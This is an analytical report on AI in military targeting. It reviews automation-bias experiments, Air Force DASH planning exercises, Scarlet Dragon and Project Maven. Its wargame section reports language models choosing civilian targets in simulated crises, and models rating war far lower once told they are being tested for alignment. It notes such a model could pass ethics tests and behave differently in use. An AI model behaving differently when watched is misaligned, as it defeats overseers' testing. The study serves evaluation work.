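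*Trust but verify*, an earlier commentary (Lushenko, 2024), described service members as questioning the merits of human-machine teaming. The later ratings look more like conditional acceptance. Several features averaged about 0.65, where 0.5 is neutral. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but also accepted that it would be a big part of the future.

The officers gave opinions about systems described to them, which do not show how well they would catch a system's errors. An officer who strongly distrusts autonomous weapons may still accept a wrong label on a screen. The descriptions also gave the system's precision and the number of civilians it killed, which nobody in a command post knows in advance. Lushenko applies the results to advice on strategy, but the officers were rating a technology used by forces in the field.

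### Time pressure

The previous section's argument about queues depended on how much worse people check when they have less time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate beside each image. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second time limit.

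To measure how far the machine pulled people towards its own answer, the researchers calculated

weight on advice = change from first estimate / (change from first estimate + remaining distance to the machine's estimate)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the machine's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small difference. In this example, it would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%.

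Rosbach and colleagues also looked at a practical threshold, because large errors matter more than small shifts. A tissue sample needs about 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing to work. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had first been on the right side of the threshold followed mistaken machine advice to the wrong side. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without it, but the experts missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

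In another 29 cases, correct advice moved a wrong estimate to the correct side of the threshold. So among the answers that followed the machine across the threshold, more got worse than got better. A commander who saw only the experts' average accuracy, which the machine improved, would have missed this.

The experiment did not find the steep loss of accuracy that Bartolucci and Vivo assumed for hurried reviewers. But with 19 cases in each condition, it could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. The experts might also have changed some of their answers after two weeks even without machine advice. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, time pressure in a hospital comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown on a few images does not reproduce. Nor does it reproduce the pressure on a targeting staff in its eleventh hour of nominations. Some earlier experiments found more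 reliance on machine advice under time pressure, and others found less.

Experts with more years in the field relied somewhat less on the machine, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who were more confident in their answers when working with the machine had relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of an independent check.

### The timing of advice

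If an assistant answers instantly, its user may never form an independent view. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the ground from a simulated drone. When an object came into view, a coloured frame around it showed whether the AI assistant had classified it as a target. Participants had two and a half seconds to press a button to agree or disagree. One version of the assistant was faster but less accurate than the other.

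When the assistant was right, people were correct 87% and 90% of the time with the two versions. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50% with the fast version and 61% with the slow one.

The researchers then simulated teams by combining the individual answers. When the assistant was wrong, simulated teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with the fast version and 100% with the slow one. Pooling answers works well when people make different mistakes, because those who are right can outvote the one who is wrong. But the fast assistant led many people into the same mistake. On a targeting staff, a second and third reviewer who see the same label as the first may therefore add much less protection than their number suggests.

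Baker and colleagues overstate the effect of the fast assistant when they call it "blind compliance". Someone who obeyed a wrong frame every time would have scored zero, so a score of 50% means people overruled the machine about half the time. The experiment cannot separate timing from accuracy, because the slow assistant was also more accurate. The teams never worked together but were formed by recombining 17 people's answers in millions of ways, which gives precise figures about those 17 people but not about operators in general.

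The researchers also recorded brain activity, hoping to find signs of what a person had seen before the machine's advice influenced them. Using these signals when combining the answers raised accuracy from 74% to 82% in the eight-person teams misled by the fast assistant. A slower display would be much simpler to try first.

### Higher stakes

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people check more carefully when lives depend on the answer. The 52 participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease from pictures of invented creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI system that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild, and they could lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy. The other group read that it was life-threatening, and they could lose £4.50.

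People in the high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI but were no more accurate, and they followed wrong advice more often. In the low-stakes group, people who thought for longer were more likely to stand by a correct answer when the AI's advice contradicted it, but this advantage disappeared in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may doubt their own judgment and defer to the AI, perhaps because it lets them share the responsibility.

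A few pounds matter far less than a life, and both groups later rated the diagnosis as equally important, so the experiment may not have changed the perceived stakes much. Still, the result weakens the assumption that more checking catches more errors. In the queueing model, a commander who considers a wrong strike extremely serious makes the staff check more items. Johnson's participants spent more time checking, but this did not help them catch the machine's errors.

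### Explanations

Another approach is to have the machine explain its advice. Laura Marusich of the US Army's research laboratory and her colleagues tested this with 320 online volunteers (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*). The volunteers used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income exceeded a set level. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

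No style of explanation made people more accurate. Neutral explanations made them follow the machine significantly more often than the prediction alone did. Mildly persuasive explanations appeared to have a similar effect, though the evidence was weaker. The extreme ones had less effect and made people slower. A further, unplanned analysis suggested that the extra reliance did not help because much of it was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

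A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so a well-written explanation is little evidence that the prediction is correct. In targeting, an explanation such as "this vehicle matches the length and wheel spacing of a known launcher" could make an analyst more willing to accept a label without making the label more reliable. An explanation would be more useful if it pointed to something the analyst could check in the image, but this experiment did not test that.

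### Own answer first, stated confidence and independent checks

The most obvious safeguard is to require people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call measures like this cognitive forcing, because they make a person think before accepting advice, and Johnson describes earlier results with them as promising. But the newer experiments do not establish how well the rule works, because the West Point cadets, the pathologists and Johnson's participants all gave their own answer first, with no comparison group that saw the advice first.

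They do show that the rule is not complete protection. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and still moved about halfway to the machine's. People may also cling to their first answer, which would make them reject good advice as well as bad. This may be one reason so few people in the West Point experiment switched. The rule also takes time, since a reviewer has to study every image instead of glancing at the label.

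Showing the uncertainty of machine predictions has somewhat better support. Marusich and colleagues report that in their earlier work, from 2024, people made better decisions when they saw a prediction's uncertainty along with the prediction. Uncertainty estimates give a reviewer a reason to spend longer on some items than on others. They work only if labels marked 90% are right about nine times in ten, including in places unlike those in the training data. The cadets' response to the testing labels suggests that officers would use such estimates, which makes their accuracy more important.

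Some evidence also supports prompting people to check the machine's output. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of several measures to stop people from relying too much on language models. A reminder that stayed on the screen tended to improve how people relied on the models, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which concluded that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

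Independent verification in a command post would require consulting different information, because a second look at the same labelled image is a much weaker check.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, a person and a machine together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The difference in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was −0.23. If scores typically spread by 10 points, the pair would score 2.3 points lower.

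The average combines tasks where people were better than the machine, and adding the machine improved the result, with tasks where the machine was better, and adding the person made the result worse. Suppose a machine identifies 90% of vehicles correctly, a person 70% and the two together 84%. The machine's help has raised the person's accuracy by 14 points, but the person has overruled the machine often enough that together they score six points below the machine alone.

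Those experiments mostly predate chatbots, and the same researchers have since updated the work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, and it updates automatically as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs again did better than people working alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35).

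The problem has therefore persisted even with much more capable machines. But the second figure comes from the small minority of experiments that also tested the machine alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The update also excludes simple classifiers, so the 2024 analysis is probably the better guide to software that labels vehicles in drone video, while the 2026 analysis is probably the better guide to language models that draft plans.

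The update also found that pairs did better when the person and the machine divided a task between them than when they did not. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that machines should predict while people judge. But the finding is a correlation across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues say it needs a direct test. They also found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and the same caution applies. For the kind of task it used, Marusich's experiment is better evidence about explanations because it compared the same predictions with and without them.

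A staff may have reason to keep its reviewers even where the machine scores higher. An average score counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects ten launchers but recognises one school may lower the score and still be worth having. Experiments with an answer key also cannot measure judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense.

### What carries over to a command post

The machine was wrong half the time in the West Point experiment and in 30% of cases in Johnson's. No armed force would knowingly field a labelling program with such high error rates, so the percentages from these experiments do not carry over to military use. A better machine makes fewer errors, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy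 varied. An analyst who has confirmed 200 correct boxes in a row may be less likely to notice an error than a volunteer who has just seen the machine fail.

The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box and the image together. This may be part of why the cadets resisted bad advice, and an analyst who never forms a separate view could be easier to mislead.

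Marusich's volunteers learned after every choice whether they had been right, and the cadets did so during practice. But a targeting staff may get its damage assessment late or never learn what it hit. Without that feedback, even careful people cannot learn where the machine is weak.

Most experiments also put one person in front of one machine for less than an hour. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with software agents and found little research on how such teams form or how they improve over the long term. A command post runs for months. Its members pick up one another's habits and work under ranks and standing orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the result will be bad even if no individual is biased. Research on individuals would not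 detect this problem.

The directions of the effects are more likely than their sizes to hold for officers. It would be unwise to assume that machine advice will not sway them when it swayed experienced pathologists, or that a persuasive explanation will help them when it did not help anyone else. An armed force choosing between two displays can treat these results as reasons to test particular features, such as a delay before the label appears or an accuracy figure for the local terrain.

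Military staffs can also use the method of these experiments, which may be more useful than any of the findings. A staff can insert nominations it knows to be false into a training shift and count how many its reviewers catch, first with 100 nominations to review and then with 1,000. That would supply the catch rate missing from the calculations in the previous section, for the software and people that will actually be used. Air Force trials of planning software have already had officers and machines work on the same problems in exercises.

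## Exercises and wargames: machine speed measured against human staffs

The US Air Force ran three exercises in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each time, teams of programmers in Las Vegas had about two weeks to build planning tools, which military crews tried out in simulated battles. Most crew members were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight.

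Each round covered a small part of their job. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). DASH covered three of those 13.

### The three rounds of 2025

In the first round, in April, crews decided which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for dealing with something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and one Air Force team wrote software to help them. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that the average decision time of crews using the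 software fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

All the crews did the unaided run first, so they had more practice by the time they used the software. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software by giving half the crews the software first. Practice alone is unlikely to make trained people seven times faster within two weeks, but it may account for part of the gain.

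Six companies and one military team took part in the second round, in July, which involved choosing the best available weapon for a target. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people, and one company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% with a single correction.

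Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. That makes the software 120 times faster per set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, called it "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). A battle manager in the same article put the unaided process at about ten minutes, not 16. They were probably timing different things, and neither Claude nor Ohlund explained when timing started and stopped.

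Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. In one example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks. A reviewer who doesn't consider the weather could easily miss this kind of error, because the aircraft, weapon and target may all look right.

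In the third round, in September, crews had to produce complete courses of action. Their problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reported that the software generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard.

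### What the 97 percent leaves out

Henley does not say who judged the plans, define "viable and tactically valid" or report whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The standard could have a large effect on the scores. Software stores every figure, so it would do very well if judges mainly checked range, fuel and timing. The gap might be smaller if they also considered whether a plan would surprise the enemy or leave a reserve for the next day.

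The 97% is also the score of the best system, and the Air Force published no average for the others. The best score overstates how well the typical system did, and some of the winner's lead may be luck. If seven equally good systems each had an 80% chance of producing a valid plan, and judges marked 20 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 91% on average. Luck of that size cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect a lower score from the same system next time. The published results do not include the number of plans judged, so nobody outside the programme can work out how much lower.

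Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers put the crews under stress and deliberately chose problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan for ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. The company behind the 97% score had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

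The comparison is still informative because people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and staffs in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. Under those conditions, a program that retains the whole briefing has an advantage over a person who forgets half of it. But the 48% figure comes from hurried people doing unfamiliar work, and an experienced joint staff might do much better. An armed force would also have to prepare its data for the software in wartime, when new information arrives in whatever form the sender used. The programmers had two weeks and used 2025 AI models, though, so a tool built now with more time would probably make fewer errors.

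The published results also omit how good the plans were after people edited them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. Her changes may have improved them, but if a system's plans are 97% valid and its users' own plans are 48% valid, some changes will probably make a good plan worse. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist on the project, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed found the opposite on average (see the previous section). The Air Force could test Frost's prediction by having the same judges mark the software's plans before and after people edit them.

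### Three hundred options per problem

The 6,000 solutions from the second round average about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem, three to five times as long as people took to solve it by hand. Reading all 6,000 would take 16 hours and 40 minutes.

The run lasted an hour, so one person handling the problems in turn would have three minutes for each. In that time, a battle manager can read 18 of the 300 options, or 6%. A crew of five who divided the list could read 90, or 30%.

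The software ranked its options by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, and battle managers worked from the ranked list without being expected to read all of it. If they read only the first 18 of 300 options, the ranking had in effect eliminated the other 282 without human review.

That may be a sensible arrangement, since people use search engines in the same way. It works if the best options are near the top, but the share of valid options in the whole list does not show whether they are. At 70% validity, 90 of the 300 options would not work, and a good ranking would put them at the bottom. But a program that suggests an infrared weapon on a cloudy day because it ignores cloud will also rank that weapon as highly as it would on a clear day. It may even rank it above a weapon that would work, because it seems quicker or cheaper. A more useful test would count how many of the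 top five options are valid and how often an expert finds a much better one further down.

The number of options is also a poor measure of how much choice the commander has. Three hundred options could include a dozen different ideas, or just one with small changes in aircraft and timing. Four plans with different risks might give a commander more choice than a ranked list of hundreds.

The software suggested options that people would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software therefore helps him most with the options he is least able to check.

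Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, recommended keeping each use of AI narrow enough that people still have a good intuition of what the result should be (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). That would help people catch errors but would also exclude some of the unfamiliar options that made the software useful to Mucheberger.

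Another approach is to test plans in a simulation before anyone reads them. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a system that the US Army's Cyber Institute is developing so commanders can explore courses of action during live operations, which current command platforms do not let them do. A simulation could discard plans that run out of fuel or arrive late, leaving fewer for people to judge. It would catch the infrared error only if it included clouds. The DASH simulator could not fully represent weather, so staff had to announce airfield closures and delays themselves.

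Ohlund expects software to take over more of the selection. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he described a person on the loop as someone who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has sorted, prioritised and sequenced the recommendations. Unlike on-the-loop supervision of weapons, this arrangement keeps human approval, but people are less involved in working out what to approve.

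### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force linked the three tasks in an event called MASH. One program recommended actions against a target, a second matched weapons to those actions, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other resources needed to carry them out. Six companies and a military team built the tools, and members of the Space Force joined the crews.

Linking programs lets errors accumulate. If three programs are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one, then the chain is right about 73% of the time. At 97% each, it is right about 91% of the time. The Air Force has not released the figure that would show how accurate the real chain was. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was still under way, though early trends showed a significant gain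 in speed.

Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the software (Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). His team also had another week of practice, and the programmers had spent that week adapting the tools to the crews' feedback. His estimate is still useful because it covers the time people took to finish a task, not just the time the software took to respond.

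| Round | Activity timed | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Crews making decisions with software | 7 times |
| July 2025 | Software producing options | 16 times (Ohlund), or 120 times per set of plans (from Claude's figures) |
| September 2025 | Software producing plans | More than 19 times |
| May 2026 | One crew completing tasks with software | 5 to 6 times |

The gains are much smaller when the measured time includes human work, as the bottleneck formula predicts. If the software's part now took no time, a gain of five to seven times would mean that human work took up between a seventh and a fifth of the original time. These gains are rough figures from different tasks, and one is a single officer's impression, but they give a better idea of what a command post might gain than the 400-fold figure does. They still leave out the final approval, because an air battle manager prepares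 space and cyber options for a senior commander and has no authority to carry them out.

The Air Force held another DASH round in July 2026, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, published by Air Combat Command. Teams again built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working, and software measured each trial as it happened, but the article reports no speeds or accuracy rates. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. This makes them more like war but harder to score, because judges who disagree about the right plan cannot simply mark plans as valid or invalid.

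### Twenty soldiers and two thousand

The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which the 18th Airborne Corps started in 2020, are the source of a much-repeated claim about staff numbers. One of the corps's generals explained in a conference speech that soldiers used machine learning to find possible targets in images of wide areas, then sent those targets digitally to a unit that could fire (MeriTalk, 2024). The corps and several technology companies developed the Maven Smart System through these exercises, and CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents that process as a success.

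CSET found that the corps had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US advocacy group, says that the corps did this with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000.

That would be a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the comparison depends on who is counted. The 20 are the soldiers in the exercise, and Maven also needs engineers, people who label training images, and intelligence staff who operate the satellites and drones. If the 2,000 includes the people who supported the 2003 cell, a fair comparison would add the people who support Maven. With 200 of them, the reduction would still be very large, at about ninefold.

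The two groups also worked under different conditions. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, with real civilians near its targets and an enemy trying to hide. An exercise can include decoys and simulated civilians, but nobody dies if a soldier overlooks a school. The comparison concerns efficiency and does not show that the 20 soldiers identified targets as accurately or weighed harm to civilians as carefully as the 2003 cell. It also does not separate the effect of AI from about two decades of progress in networks, sensors and ordinary software. Putting several disconnected systems on one screen would reduce the number of people needed even without machine learning.

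CSET also reported the corps's goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A single commander would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 soldiers divided the decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. That may be enough time to decide whether to send a drone to look at a road, but not to judge whether a strike would cause too much harm to the people living beside it. The goal makes sense only if most of the 1,000 decisions are routine and the staff can tell in advance which ones are not.

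The exercises have since expanded beyond targeting. The U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* describes a December 2025 exercise in which soldiers, airmen, Marines and companies tested drones and defences against them while sharing targeting data through Maven. Repeating the staffing comparison in such an exercise, with false targets included and all support staff counted, would be far more informative than the original.

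### Language models as wargame players

DASH and Scarlet Dragon mainly tested whether software could find targets and work out how to strike them. A commander also has to decide whether a strike is worth carrying out, which requires what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment. Researchers have used wargames to study how language models make such decisions.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and also from one another. Those models are now far out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Agreement with experts would not prove good judgment, because experts disagree with one another and a fictional crisis has no real outcome to check their choices against.

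In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which targets models choose by running 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 playing the governments over several turns. All three models chose some civilian targets, which the law of war forbids, and the rate of such breaches ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini ordered 0.90. The average number of civilian casualties assigned to the models' chosen actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

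Newer models may break these rules less often, and Drinkall tested general-purpose models not adapted for military use. He also had no human players for comparison, so the results cannot show whether a human staff would have chosen better. The difference between the models is the more useful finding, because an armed force that picks a model for its speed or price may unknowingly choose a different tolerance for civilian deaths. The rise over time suggests that testers should follow a model through a whole crisis, since a single question at the start would not have revealed it.

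In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Each model rated its willingness from 0 to 100. Forecasts described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as low or high, which makes 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times.

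The models also rated every combination ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added to the start of the prompt. Alignment here means that an AI system acts according to human goals and values. The added sentence lowered the average rating for willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3. The rating fell for all 20 models, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

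The sentence also changed which facts affected the ratings most. Chupilkin measured how far each model's rating moved when a forecast changed from low to high, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). He did this separately for each version of the prompt so that generally lower ratings would not make every effect look smaller.

| Forecast changed from low to high | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
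|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The first and third forecasts made war more attractive, and the other three made it less so. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12, mainly because success and public support counted for less. The effect of civilian deaths increased only slightly, which could be chance. Military deaths and economic cost also counted for less, so the models did not become more sensitive to the costs of war in general.

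Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence could have worked as an instruction to give human values more weight. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of "human values". It also used a scenario with little detail, required a numerical answer and had no human comparison group, so the low average ratings are not evidence that these models would be safe advisers in a real crisis.

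The result complicates testing a model before a staff uses it. Military prompts often include statements of purpose, such as the commander's intent, and any of them might change how a model weighs the same forecasts. A model could also pass an ethics test that it recognises as a test, then weigh success more heavily in daily use. Testers can check for such shifts by running each scenario with and without the statements of purpose, and by recording both the model's answer and which facts changed it.

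## Systems in use: what wartime records show

Nobody has used the DASH tools against a real enemy, but US forces have used versions of Maven since 2017. They used it first on drone video from Somalia and most recently in the 2026 war with Iran, where they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Wartime records come from real staffs with real targets, but there are no known correct answers to check the staffs' decisions against, and governments keep most of the records secret. Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson based on hundreds of interviews. Articles that give the same figure have often taken it from her.

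### From drone video to Iran

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Manson's book how the programme began. A colleague of Drew Cukor paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, who approved the programme in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

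In December, the team installed its first algorithms at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, where they worked badly. Manson told Hendrix in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked everything it recognised. The special operations troops found the marks distracting and disconnected the software.

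The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone analysts' work. This person persuaded the analysts to try the software again and helped adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the analysts had all missed. The models were still poor, so some of the early progress probably came from the interface and having an expert in the room.

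By the end of 2018, Maven was in use at more than 60 sites. Google, which had supplied some of the algorithms, did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir built the map display that became the Maven Smart System. The 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In one trial that summer, a program scanned satellite images, suggested a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it, then sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

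The war in Ukraine was the first large test. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the corps helped set up a targeting cell in Europe, but its algorithms had not learned to recognise tanks in snow. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes staff calling technology companies to have models retrained overnight, using images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, and the programme narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine.

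By May, the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", each with an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. Officials avoided the word "target" so that the United States would not appear to be fighting Russia directly. With Maven's help, the corps sent 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

Maven then spread through all the US services, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. In March 2026, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. By then it was also "at the center" of the strikes on Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

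### What language models added

The map in Maven's interface can draw on drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In Ukraine, Maven also took in social media and could alert users when someone posted a video of an explosion.

More sources help most when they are independent. If radar and a drone each detect a launcher, the second detection confirms the first. But if an intelligence report repeats what the drone's software detected, an analyst who sees both on the map may not realize that they come from the same detection.

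Language models now provide another way to use all this. Palantir has offered Anthropic's Claude on classified networks since announcing a partnership with Anthropic in November 2024, although the Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic. Manson says the language models speed up the steps around finding objects in images but do not find the objects themselves. According to CSIS, one tool lets users analyse documents they upload, a second provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions that use language models. Another feature helps staff with the usually slow task of working through the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies.

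An analyst could ask such an assistant which launchers moved near a river overnight and get a list of four. If one of the four is the water tanker that the vision software mislabelled, the analyst now sees only a line of text, without the picture that might have exposed the mistake. A fluent summary could make people more likely to accept the error, as with the explanations in Marusich's experiment. A link from each line to the original image would help, if analysts had time to open it.

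Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that the people developing Maven counted six points in their decision process that involved a human. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human role was becoming supervisory. People still made the final decision to strike. But an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first told her that he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up. GZERO Media (2026) adds that he had little insight into why the machine had flagged them.

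One officer's recollection does not show how most people use Maven, and quick acceptance may be reasonable when a tank is obvious. But CSIS overstates the case for Maven when it writes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, because it gives good evidence for the speed but none for the rigour.

### How much faster

The published speed figures come from people with different interests, and they measure different things.

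| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of US Central Command | Days and hours cut to seconds | Unspecified processes |
| Accounts of the Army's exercises | More than 12 hours cut to under a minute | Passing one target to a unit that can fire |
| Unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Five times faster with language models | Targeting as a whole |
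| Palantir | Number of users doubled every six months | Adoption of the software |
| Manson | Under 100 targets a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Capacity to handle targets |
| CSIS | Ten times as many as before Maven | Targets struck in the first day of the Iran war |

The exercise figure, reported in Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*, starts from the first attempt in 2020, when soldiers and Marines had to pass a message between their services' systems. Software connecting the two systems would have saved most of those 12 hours without any AI. Palantir's growth claim is more about sales than speed. CSIS extrapolated from that claim to estimate that Maven had roughly 80,000 users in 2026, up from the 20,000 reported a year earlier.

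The most striking claim is that the number of targets rose from under 100 to 5,000 a day. The claimed rise combines a tenfold speedup from computer vision with a further fivefold speedup from language models. Accounts word the claim differently. In GZERO Media's, the system could "process" 5,000 targets, while in *Point, click, destroy*, America can "identify and hit" that many. AI Directory, a website that summarised the book, wrote that the increase occurred "in some cases". Hitting 5,000 targets takes aircraft, weapons and crews as well as the data handling needed to process 5,000 detections.

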